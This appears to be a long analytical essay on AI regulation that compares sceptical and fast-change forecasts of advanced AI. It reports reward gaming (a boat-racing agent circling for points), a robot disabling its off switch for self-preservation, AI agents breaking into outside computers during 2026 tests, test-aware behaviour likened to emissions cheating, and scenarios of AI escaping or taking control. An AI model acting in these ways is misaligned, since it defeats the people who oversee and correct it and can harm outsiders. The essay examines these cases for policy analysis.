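Mueller objects that AGI has no agreed definition. According to *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, a Georgia Tech summary in Neuroscience News, some computer scientists mean a machine that matches human intelligence and others mean one that surpasses it, and both groups rely on an unsettled idea of human intelligence. Mueller accepts that machines calculate far faster than people but denies that this makes them creative or capable of complex problem-solving. He adds that physics limits how big a machine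 can be and how much it can compute.

The physical limits are real but probably a long way off. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence in a small object that uses little power. To rule out greater intelligence, Mueller would have to show that a warehouse-sized machine with its own power station could not beat the brain. Chalmers's AI++ doesn't have to be unlimited either. Mueller's remark about complex problems quickly became outdated, because language models can now solve some research problems in mathematics.

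The objection about definitions is a bigger problem for a statute than for a forecast. If a law banned AGI, a judge would have to choose between the competing definitions, and a developer could truthfully deny having built AGI under at least one of them. But people can measure a process without agreeing on where it ends. Life insurers, for example, set their prices by how the death rate rises with age, even though nobody can say exactly when old age begins. An inspector could track Good's process from year to year in the same way, without deciding whether any model had general intelligence.

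Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the dispute to disagreements about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and what path technology follows over the long term, so better knowledge of current software would not settle all of it. They identify the historian Henry Adams as a forerunner of Kurzweil. In 1904, Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

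Fisher and Severini also distinguish people who think the transformation is inevitable, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, from people who think it is likely. Mueller's word "myth" fits the first group much better, because a claim of inevitability needs very strong evidence. A regulator does not need the transformation to be inevitable, as the licensing example showed.

### Goals without desires

Mueller bases his objection to anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human motives, partly on an AI system that played a boat-racing video game. The system learned that it could collect more points by going in circles than by trying to win. According to Neuroscience News, Mueller blames a faulty reward and says the machine had not acquired a will of its own. He says clever people also find ways to do harm while obeying rules, but programmers can reprogram a machine that does something wrong.

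The boat example also supports the other side. The boat had no desires, but it still abandoned the race because circling scored better. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, likewise describes a danger that involves no malice. A highly capable system might treat human oversight as an obstacle to its task and cause a catastrophe through "indifference to human survival".

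Something like self-preservation can arise in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off. If it can foresee this and chooses the plan most likely to deliver the coffee, it will tend to favour plans that disable the switch. The robot would have to plan well and act with little supervision, but it wouldn't need to fear death. The argument was easier to dismiss as speculation before 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

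Regulators already deal with harmful machine behaviour without asking about the machine's motives. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Inspectors who relied on that test got false results, even though the cars had no intentions, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but a trained AI system could develop similar behaviour by accident if its training rewards good test results, just as the boat's training rewarded points.

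Mueller's confidence in reprogramming depends on somebody noticing the fault and knowing how to remove it. The boat's fault was visible on a screen. Language models are harder to correct, because no single line of code contains the bad behaviour. Two other critics of AGI, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, make this point in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that getting such models to perform well is like alchemy, and that a model may give no signal when it meets a situation it handles badly.

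The warning about anthropomorphism is most useful when officials have to decide who is responsible. Readers of a report that "the AI" refused someone's benefits may not ask who bought the system, who set its rules and who decided that nobody needed to check its answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, lists among the risks that institutions may overstate a system's independence and so obscure the human decisions behind it. The European Parliament's idea of electronic persons had the same weakness.

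### Reaching the physical world

Mueller calls the belief in unlimited physical power "omnipotence". A data centre cannot repair itself, generate its own electricity or move objects. He argues that an AI system would need its own infrastructure and robots that obey it before people could lose control of it.

Serious damage takes much less than that. In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and petrol stations ran dry, although the criminals had not tampered with the pipeline itself. A system with internet access could do similar harm. It could also pay people to act for it or persuade them to, as Vinge's confined machine did when it got out by giving its keepers advice.

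Mueller's argument is stronger when applied to extinction or a permanent takeover. Both would require far more than a successful break-in, and any system that attempted them would still depend on people who run power stations and make chips. Regulators can also use that dependence. A government can find a large data centre, inspect it and cut off its electricity, provided it acts in time and nobody has copied the model elsewhere.

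### What to examine instead

Mueller would abandon the idea of a universal AI law and leave each use of AI to the people who understand it. Medical regulators, drug companies and doctors can oversee AI in medicine, while copyright law can cover developers who scrape text to train their models. Mueller (2025), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, adds that every problem people attribute to AI first arose during the development of the internet and other computing. He concludes that the governance of AI cannot be clearly separated from that of the wider digital economy.

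This is good advice for products with a definite use. A medicines agency knows how a bad diagnostic tool can hurt patients, and can test one without a theory of superintelligence. But a general-purpose model has no single use, and Good's process would begin in the laboratory before release, where no medical or copyright authority supervises what a developer's own agents do. Mueller could correctly reply that the law on computer crime and liability already protects outsiders, but that law mostly operates after the harm.

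Farrell and Shalizi trace today's debate to Vinge and call it a scandal that his 1990s dream still shapes the debate. This is a weak refutation, because Good had described the mechanism as an engineering problem three decades earlier, and an idea can be true even if novelists like it. Farrell and Shalizi's questions for regulators are more useful. Like the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's effects to depend heavily on existing institutions. They compare AI models with markets and bureaucracies, which also simplify a complicated world to make it manageable, and ask what each simplification leaves out and who gains from the omission.

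In one of their examples, traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers did not have to inspect each load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a more valuable grade. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to campaign against a system that looked purely technical.

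Suppose an agency uses a language model to summarise 50,000 public comments on a draft rule. The model will probably be good at finding complaints that thousands of people share, but it may miss the one letter from a nurse who has noticed a danger nobody else foresaw. Statistical models trade performance in rare cases for good performance on average, and Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who thinks that learning about new problems is much of the point of consulting the public. A regulator who accepted their view would measure the model's errors on unusual comments separately, and would check whether a person reads the comments that fit no category and whether lobbyists have learned to write in a way the model favours.

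A rule of this kind could meet the four requirements fairly easily. The agency knows which software it uses, and the duty would begin when staff started using it. Officials could usually correct a mistake before the final rule took effect, and courts and auditors already have authority over agencies. The same rule would not help with a model that designs its successor. Farrell and Shalizi say little about that case because they think it is a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

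Their comparison nevertheless weakens Mueller's objection about motives. They point out that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, but both can still do enormous harm. In Maoist China, provincial statistics overstated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

### Diversion from present harms

In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) supports the charge of diversion with examples. He grants that governments could in theory deal with both present harms and superintelligence, but says that limited attention and political capital often force them to choose. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading developers that applied to models more powerful than the best then available.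 In his view, this largely excused companies from dealing with the faults of products already on their way to market. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy thinks Altman used hypothetical future systems to avoid hard questions about privacy and copyright.

O'Shaughnessy also worried that civil society groups would be excluded from decisions about AI. If leaders treat superintelligence as a national security matter, decisions move to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7. Civil society groups have no seat there, though they have the most experience of AI's effects on civil rights.

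His examples are good evidence that companies prefer to discuss future products, but weaker evidence that fear of superintelligence displaced work that governments would otherwise have done. The White House commitments also included research on bias and privacy, and Congress had failed for many years to pass a general privacy law before its members took an interest in superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which sets out the distraction argument premise by premise, raises a similar doubt about cause and effect. Critics say talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

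In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) look at government policy through "imaginaries", shared visions of the future that affect what people think government should do. They compare three manifestos: MIRI's warning of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's case for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with harm to marginalised communities. All three present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy.

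Oldenburg and Papyshev then find the same determinism in government policy. The American executive order of 2023, for example, included a compute threshold, which imposed a duty on developers who used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this equates scale with danger. The MIRI manifesto dates from 2025, too late to have influenced the order, but MIRI had expressed similar fears for years. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

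Some of their findings count against the claim that worrying about superintelligence diverts regulators from present harms. They describe the EU AI Act as a law about present harms. They associate Britain's AI Security Institute with catastrophic risk more closely than any other body, yet find that it also works on bias and on society's resilience. A government can evidently pay for both, although this doesn't show how much more it would have spent on present harms if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

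### Testing the distraction hypothesis

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

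Each participant in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

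The table gives the effects of reading about existential threats. The adjusted P-value estimates how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
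| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the effects on immediate harm is negative, whereas they would all be negative if the headlines had distracted people. In Study 2, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly misses statistical significance after adjustment. The effect did not reappear in Study 3. Based on that study's figures, the margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

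The two estimates are further apart than chance would usually explain, so the difference in design may matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and every participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of the statements. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and measured opinion more thoroughly. Its participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

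This is good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or misinformation, at least straight after reading them, but much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on superintelligence are not available for benefits software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the question as contested for this reason. The review sets the experiments beside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test whether interest in superintelligence diverts institutions from these harms, researchers would need to count hearings, grants or inspectors' hours before and after a surge of interest, and compare them with those of a similar body that saw no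 surge.

### Sweeping powers

Mueller says that some proposals to govern AI entail "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on their proponents. The framework could lead to such proposals because, if one careless laboratory anywhere could end humanity, a government has to watch every laboratory and every large collection of chips, and persuade or force other countries to do the same. Good envisaged one machine under the United Nations, MIRI wants a global off switch, and some American legislators have proposed banning superintelligence.

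How intrusive such a rule is depends largely on how many people can do what it forbids. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, need hardware that few companies can afford, so a duty to report very large training runs affects only a handful of companies. If cheaper methods later allowed a small group to train an equally dangerous model, the government could enforce a ban only by monitoring ordinary computers, and Mueller's fear would become realistic. O'Shaughnessy fears that licences for training would burden open-source projects and small businesses. Legislators can check this by finding out how many of these developers would exceed the proposed threshold.

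Belief in imminent AGI can also lead people to dismantle public institutions. Farrell and Shalizi report that shortly after Donald Trump's election to a second term, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of an administration's motives, and Farrell and Shalizi say the cuts had many overlapping causes. But an official who dismisses experts because of such a forecast cannot easily rehire them if AGI arrives later than expected, and the government may need some of them to inspect AI companies.

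Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that a more capable machine could do the job as imagined. In the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no calculation could settle how much of one was worth giving up for the other, so somebody had to choose. If a president hands such choices to software that executes his instructions exactly, he removes the officials who might have told him what the instructions would do in practice. Using AI in government this way also centralises power, even if nobody tries to restrict its development.

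### When the expectation changes policy

Even if AGI is a myth, regulators may have to deal with people who believe in it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves caused by expecting the technological one. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing, withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, governments and companies can act as if superintelligence were on its way long before any machine comes close.

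The expectation that AGI will transform society can speed development up or slow it down. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe this have a strong incentive to build AGI first. The same belief can lead to calls for restraint. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited their warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented a deeply divided field as united.

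Jedlička reserves the term "social singularity" for responses strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, so a speech by Guterres would not qualify. He gives no measure of that strength, so people could argue indefinitely about whether a social singularity had happened, which is the same fault Mueller finds in the concept of AGI. He also offers no new data, relying on historical analogies such as the Luddites, who broke machines in English textile mills. The mechanism itself is plausible and easier to observe, since a researcher could search the records of a bill or a budget for officials who cited the approach of AGI as their reason.

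Jedlička adds that predicting the singularity could provoke enough resistance to prevent it, which would make the prediction very hard to judge afterwards. Before January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small. A country that restricted advanced AI and then saw no intelligence explosion would face the same dispute, unless its inspectors had recorded what the systems could do before the restrictions began.

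## Planning for gradual change or for an intelligence explosion

Two policy programmes from the spring of 2025 start from opposite forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws. William MacAskill is a philosopher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, and that some institutions therefore have to exist before that begins.

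A government has to choose measures without knowing which forecast is right, but it can work out which measures would help under both and which would do damage if the forecast behind them proved wrong. The sharpest conflict is over nonproliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor's term for limits on who may build or hold powerful models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm from any source.

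### Why invention is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, habits and laws slowly adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not cause sudden economic change.

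People who expect gradual change cite the electrification of factories as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

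The need for safety slows progress further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Learning from experience is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because they can't safely learn by crashing on public roads.

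Narayanan and Kapoor think people should measure how much AI is used. In their essay's figures, which are now old, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. They expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a capable system will become powerful, and so try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop it from gaining power. For example, an agent that schedules operations in a hospital doesn't need access to the payroll. Engineers can also use automatic cut-offs, audits, and commands that staff can reverse to limit the damage it does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want such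 controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They point to Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

This is convincing for products that a customer can reject, but less so for a developer's own systems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025 to clear up misreadings, restates their thesis as a claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 did so during tests, before any customer had bought them, so the slow stages of adoption could not prevent the break-ins. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have been just as useful during those tests, but a regulator who watched only deployment would not have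 been monitoring the tests.

### What would count against gradual change

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to outperform people at forecasting and take the possibility of superhuman persuasion seriously, so testing either prediction would help in choosing between the two programmes.

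Scott Alexander, a writer who helped produce the scenario *AI 2027*, objected to the forecasting prediction, arguing that there was no reason for evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were comparing AI with trained teams using computers and good polls, not with an unaided brain. They think such teams already extract nearly all the information in the data, and that the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

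Recent evidence on persuasion counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests that use donations, because people often give to charity willingly. A fair test would have to involve persuading people to do themselves serious harm, and an ethics board is unlikely to approve that. Their prediction may therefore remain unrefuted mainly because nobody can test it properly.

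Their wider thesis is even harder to test. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They added that a breakthrough wouldn't be a reason to doubt their thesis either. This position is consistent, but it leaves adoption as the main evidence. If hospitals, banks or power companies handed consequential decisions to AI within a year or two of its becoming able to make them, the thesis would be wrong about the limits on the speed of adoption.

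They also acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement. But they doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine. A program that rewrites itself still has to wait for a drug trial to finish or a legislature to vote. Such delays protect people only to the extent that they also slow dangerous uses of AI.

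### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with research, where they think human effort is growing more slowly than AI effort. Human research effort rises by about 4 percent a year worldwide. They estimate the growth of AI effort by multiplying two trends. Each year, running a model of a given quality becomes about 10 times more efficient, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would support 25 times as many AI workers as the year before, an increase of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the human growth rate.

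At first this makes little difference, because AI contributes so little research. Once AI's total research effort matches that of human researchers, the combined effort grows nearly as fast as AI's. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is fairly likely to reach that point within two decades and could do so well within one.

Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require effort to nearly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years, which is far more than required.

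The conservative case assumes no growth in the computing power used for training and no self-reinforcing improvement in software, though MacAskill and Moorhouse give such improvement roughly even odds. Chalmers's argument depended on the assumption that each machine could design a sufficiently better successor. The conservative case needs only a very large number of roughly human-level machines that keep getting cheaper to run, so the objection about shrinking gains weakens it much less.

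The weak point is the assumption that thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a cancer trial has to follow patients for five years. A million AI researchers could choose a better drug and trial design, but they would still have to wait five years for the survival data. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, can advance quickly while others wait, and that researchers would plan each experiment far more carefully. To be cautious, they raise the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They don't base this correction on any measurement, and the right figure could be very different if experiments limit most of the fields that matter.

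Average progress across all fields may also be the wrong thing for a government to worry about. Ten years of spectacular progress in mathematics would require few new laws, but two years of rapid progress in hacking software would require several, even if medicine and energy did not advance at all.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not list what would refute their argument, but parts of it can be tested. They extrapolated a trend in which the length of machine-learning tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months, which suggested that between 2028 and 2031 AI would automate many tasks that take experts up to a month. If AI clearly failed to do this by 2031, parity would be further away. If AI did reach parity and discoveries came no faster over the following decade, the central claim would be false.

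### What has to exist beforehand

To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. People would still need time to sleep, argue and read, and parliaments would still meet on their usual schedules.

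MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers could deal with some of these problems when they arise. There is little point, for example, in searching by hand for drugs that AI may later find quickly. Other problems may need action sooner. A politician or executive might use moderately advanced AI to seize power before anyone has a superintelligence to consult, and would then control the superintelligence when it came. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and better advice may not speed this up much.

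Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows which country will get superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. The two countries could promise now to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to make such a promise and little reason to keep one. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the commitment credible would be very challenging. The proposal lacks one of the four requirements, an authority able to enforce it.

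Other proposals are more like ordinary administration. Civil servants who handle sensitive matters often cannot use the best AI models, so governments could change their security and purchasing rules and begin training staff. Developers could decide in advance what a model should do if a president gave it an order that might violate the constitution. Governments could spread data centres and chip production across several democracies so no single group controls them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want early work on the rights of digital minds and on claims to resources in space. They expect a new international agreement on space by about 2027, and note that the last major one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

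Their strangest suggestion is to start the explosion sooner. If researchers improve algorithms faster now, less room for improvement will remain later, and the fastest period may be easier to manage. This makes sense if the total amount of possible improvement is fixed and only its timing can be changed. If nobody knows how much improvement is possible, a government that followed this advice might bring the danger sooner without making it less severe at its worst.

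### "AI 2027" against events

*AI 2027* attached specific dates to the forecast of fast change. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it uses each model to help build the next. By March 2027 it has a system that outperforms the best human programmers, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence. In one ending, the company races a Chinese rival, and people lose control of the AI and die. In the other, it slows down, and people survive under the rule of a small committee.

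MacAskill and Moorhouse would not see that second ending as a solution. They reject the view that everything depends on whether AI has the right goals, and they treat rule by a few people as a separate disaster to prevent.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It concluded that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in spring 2028, about 35 months after publication instead of 23. By April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and two colleagues were using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for the length of task AI can do, shorter than the seven months MacAskill and Moorhouse had used.

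The forecasters graded their own predictions, and they graded the easy ones, since the scenario's first year is mostly about benchmarks, revenue and clumsy AI assistants. Its important claims are about what happens after AI takes over AI research, and no event before October 2026 can settle those. If the scenario happened a year late, it would make little difference to legislators, because a licensing body that takes five years to build would be too late for 2028 as well as for 2027.

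Kokotajlo's record is another reason for caution about the later chapters. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 piece *What 2026 Looks Like* eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded to one of them. A regulator might therefore trust such forecasters more about what models will do than about how voters, companies and armies will respond. When the scenario's forecasters asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, the two answered that it would be much as it was in 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people and institutions can still choose among very different futures.

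### Measures that survive a wrong forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual method of choosing policy under uncertainty, estimating the probability of each outcome and adding up the costs and benefits. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The licensing calculation would be useless to them because its result depended entirely on whether the probability was above 5 percent.

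Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its makers' intentions on a vast scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk is zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurement settled whether it was on course. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to fund research before they restrict anyone. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people reject.

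They instead favour measures that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. The table applies this standard to both programmes.

| Measure | Proposed by | If the forecast behind it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of new capabilities | Both | Still useful |
| More technical experts in government | Both | Still useful |
| Reporting of AI failures and protection for whistleblowers | Narayanan and Kapoor | Still useful |
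| Wide access to powerful AI | Both, though MacAskill and Moorhouse would withhold knowledge such as how to design bioweapons | A superintelligence may be harder to control |
| Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and competing regulators | Narayanan and Kapoor | Nobody can recall a dangerous model, and regulators may fail to act together |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Useful products arrive later, and small developers may struggle with the cost |
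| Early rules for digital minds and space resources | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Legislators spend time on distant problems and may fix the wrong categories in law |
| Licences to build powerful models and bans on open weights | Some who fear uncontrolled superintelligence | A few companies control the market, and many products share the same weaknesses |

The programmes agree on more than their forecasts would suggest. Both fear concentrated power, so both want many people to have access to advanced AI. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore need not favour nonproliferation. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but argues that their policy conclusions may still be correct, because if AI is exceptionally powerful, it would be dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

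Open-weight models are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor by their own standard. They acknowledge that promoting open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control, yet they advise governments to do so cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that changes course cannot delete a model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions would count against releasing a model whenever its dangers are still unclear.

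Narayanan and Kapoor argue against drastic measures to contain superintelligence. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. A company that cites their argument to oppose a deepfake law is therefore misusing it.

### What a few months are worth

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs and wages but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary laws. Thompson's two views are compatible. Although Kapoor and Narayanan had warned against mixing their view with that of *AI 2027*, they had also said that people could accept their economic argument without the one about safety.

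According to the reply, the speed limits explain why AI will change the labour market slowly, but they do not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well defenders have prepared.

Criminals can put AI to use faster than businesses can, which brings the two forecasts closer together. An office may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, while a gang may need only a week to use the same model against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's worries about new weapons also don't depend on the whole economy speeding up.

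Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order banning a company from releasing a model that criminals might misuse would do all three. Voluntary tests before release rank low by these criteria, and Kapoor and Narayanan think such tests could give defenders useful time.

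The history of encryption controls is a fair warning for AI regulation. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building government access into encryption products, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is limited, though, because encryption could not attack anyone by itself, as an advanced AI might.

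Their main practical objection is that limits on AI do not last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to guard, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If restrictions delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having it.

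The value of a few months' lead depends on the forecast. If progress is ten times faster than usual, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the usual rate. A government with early access to the best model could then have a large advantage over attackers using the second best. But three months is still a short time for a small hospital to replace its computers, whatever the pace of research. The estimate also applies to a world where companies release their best models and publish some of their methods. A company that kept its best system to itself and used it to build the next one could pull further ahead.

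Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restrictions are easier to adopt than resilience. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, while resilience needs money from the legislature and years of cooperation between agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies. They say resilience has been neglected because the American government does this kind of work poorly. It is awkward to defend a policy by saying it would succeed if the government were more capable, but they are probably right that a state unable to patch its hospitals' computers would also struggle to police every powerful model.

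Policies aimed at resilience can at least meet the four requirements without any forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic biology, because a terrorist with instructions from an AI still needs materials. A law could cover every company that sells synthetic DNA. It would apply when a customer orders a sequence that matches a known pathogen, and the company could stop the order before shipping it. Inspectors could check compliance by placing test orders. The rule would work equally well against someone who learned the method from a library.

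### How far ahead anyone can see

Regulators who prepare for future AI have to imagine it first, and many people distrust that exercise. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar (2025) takes their objections seriously, including the familiar charges of hype and diversion and the danger that people will predict the future from the technology alone. For example, some writers expected synthetic text and images to destroy democracy by themselves, but elections in 2024 turned out to be more complicated.

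Lazar, a philosopher, still thinks anticipation is necessary when progress is rapid, discoveries can reach society quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some way to influence those outcomes early. He thinks AI clearly meets the first and third conditions. He also thinks it meets the fourth unusually well, because people can shape an AI system's behaviour while they build it, whereas an ethicist has little say over a drug's side effects.

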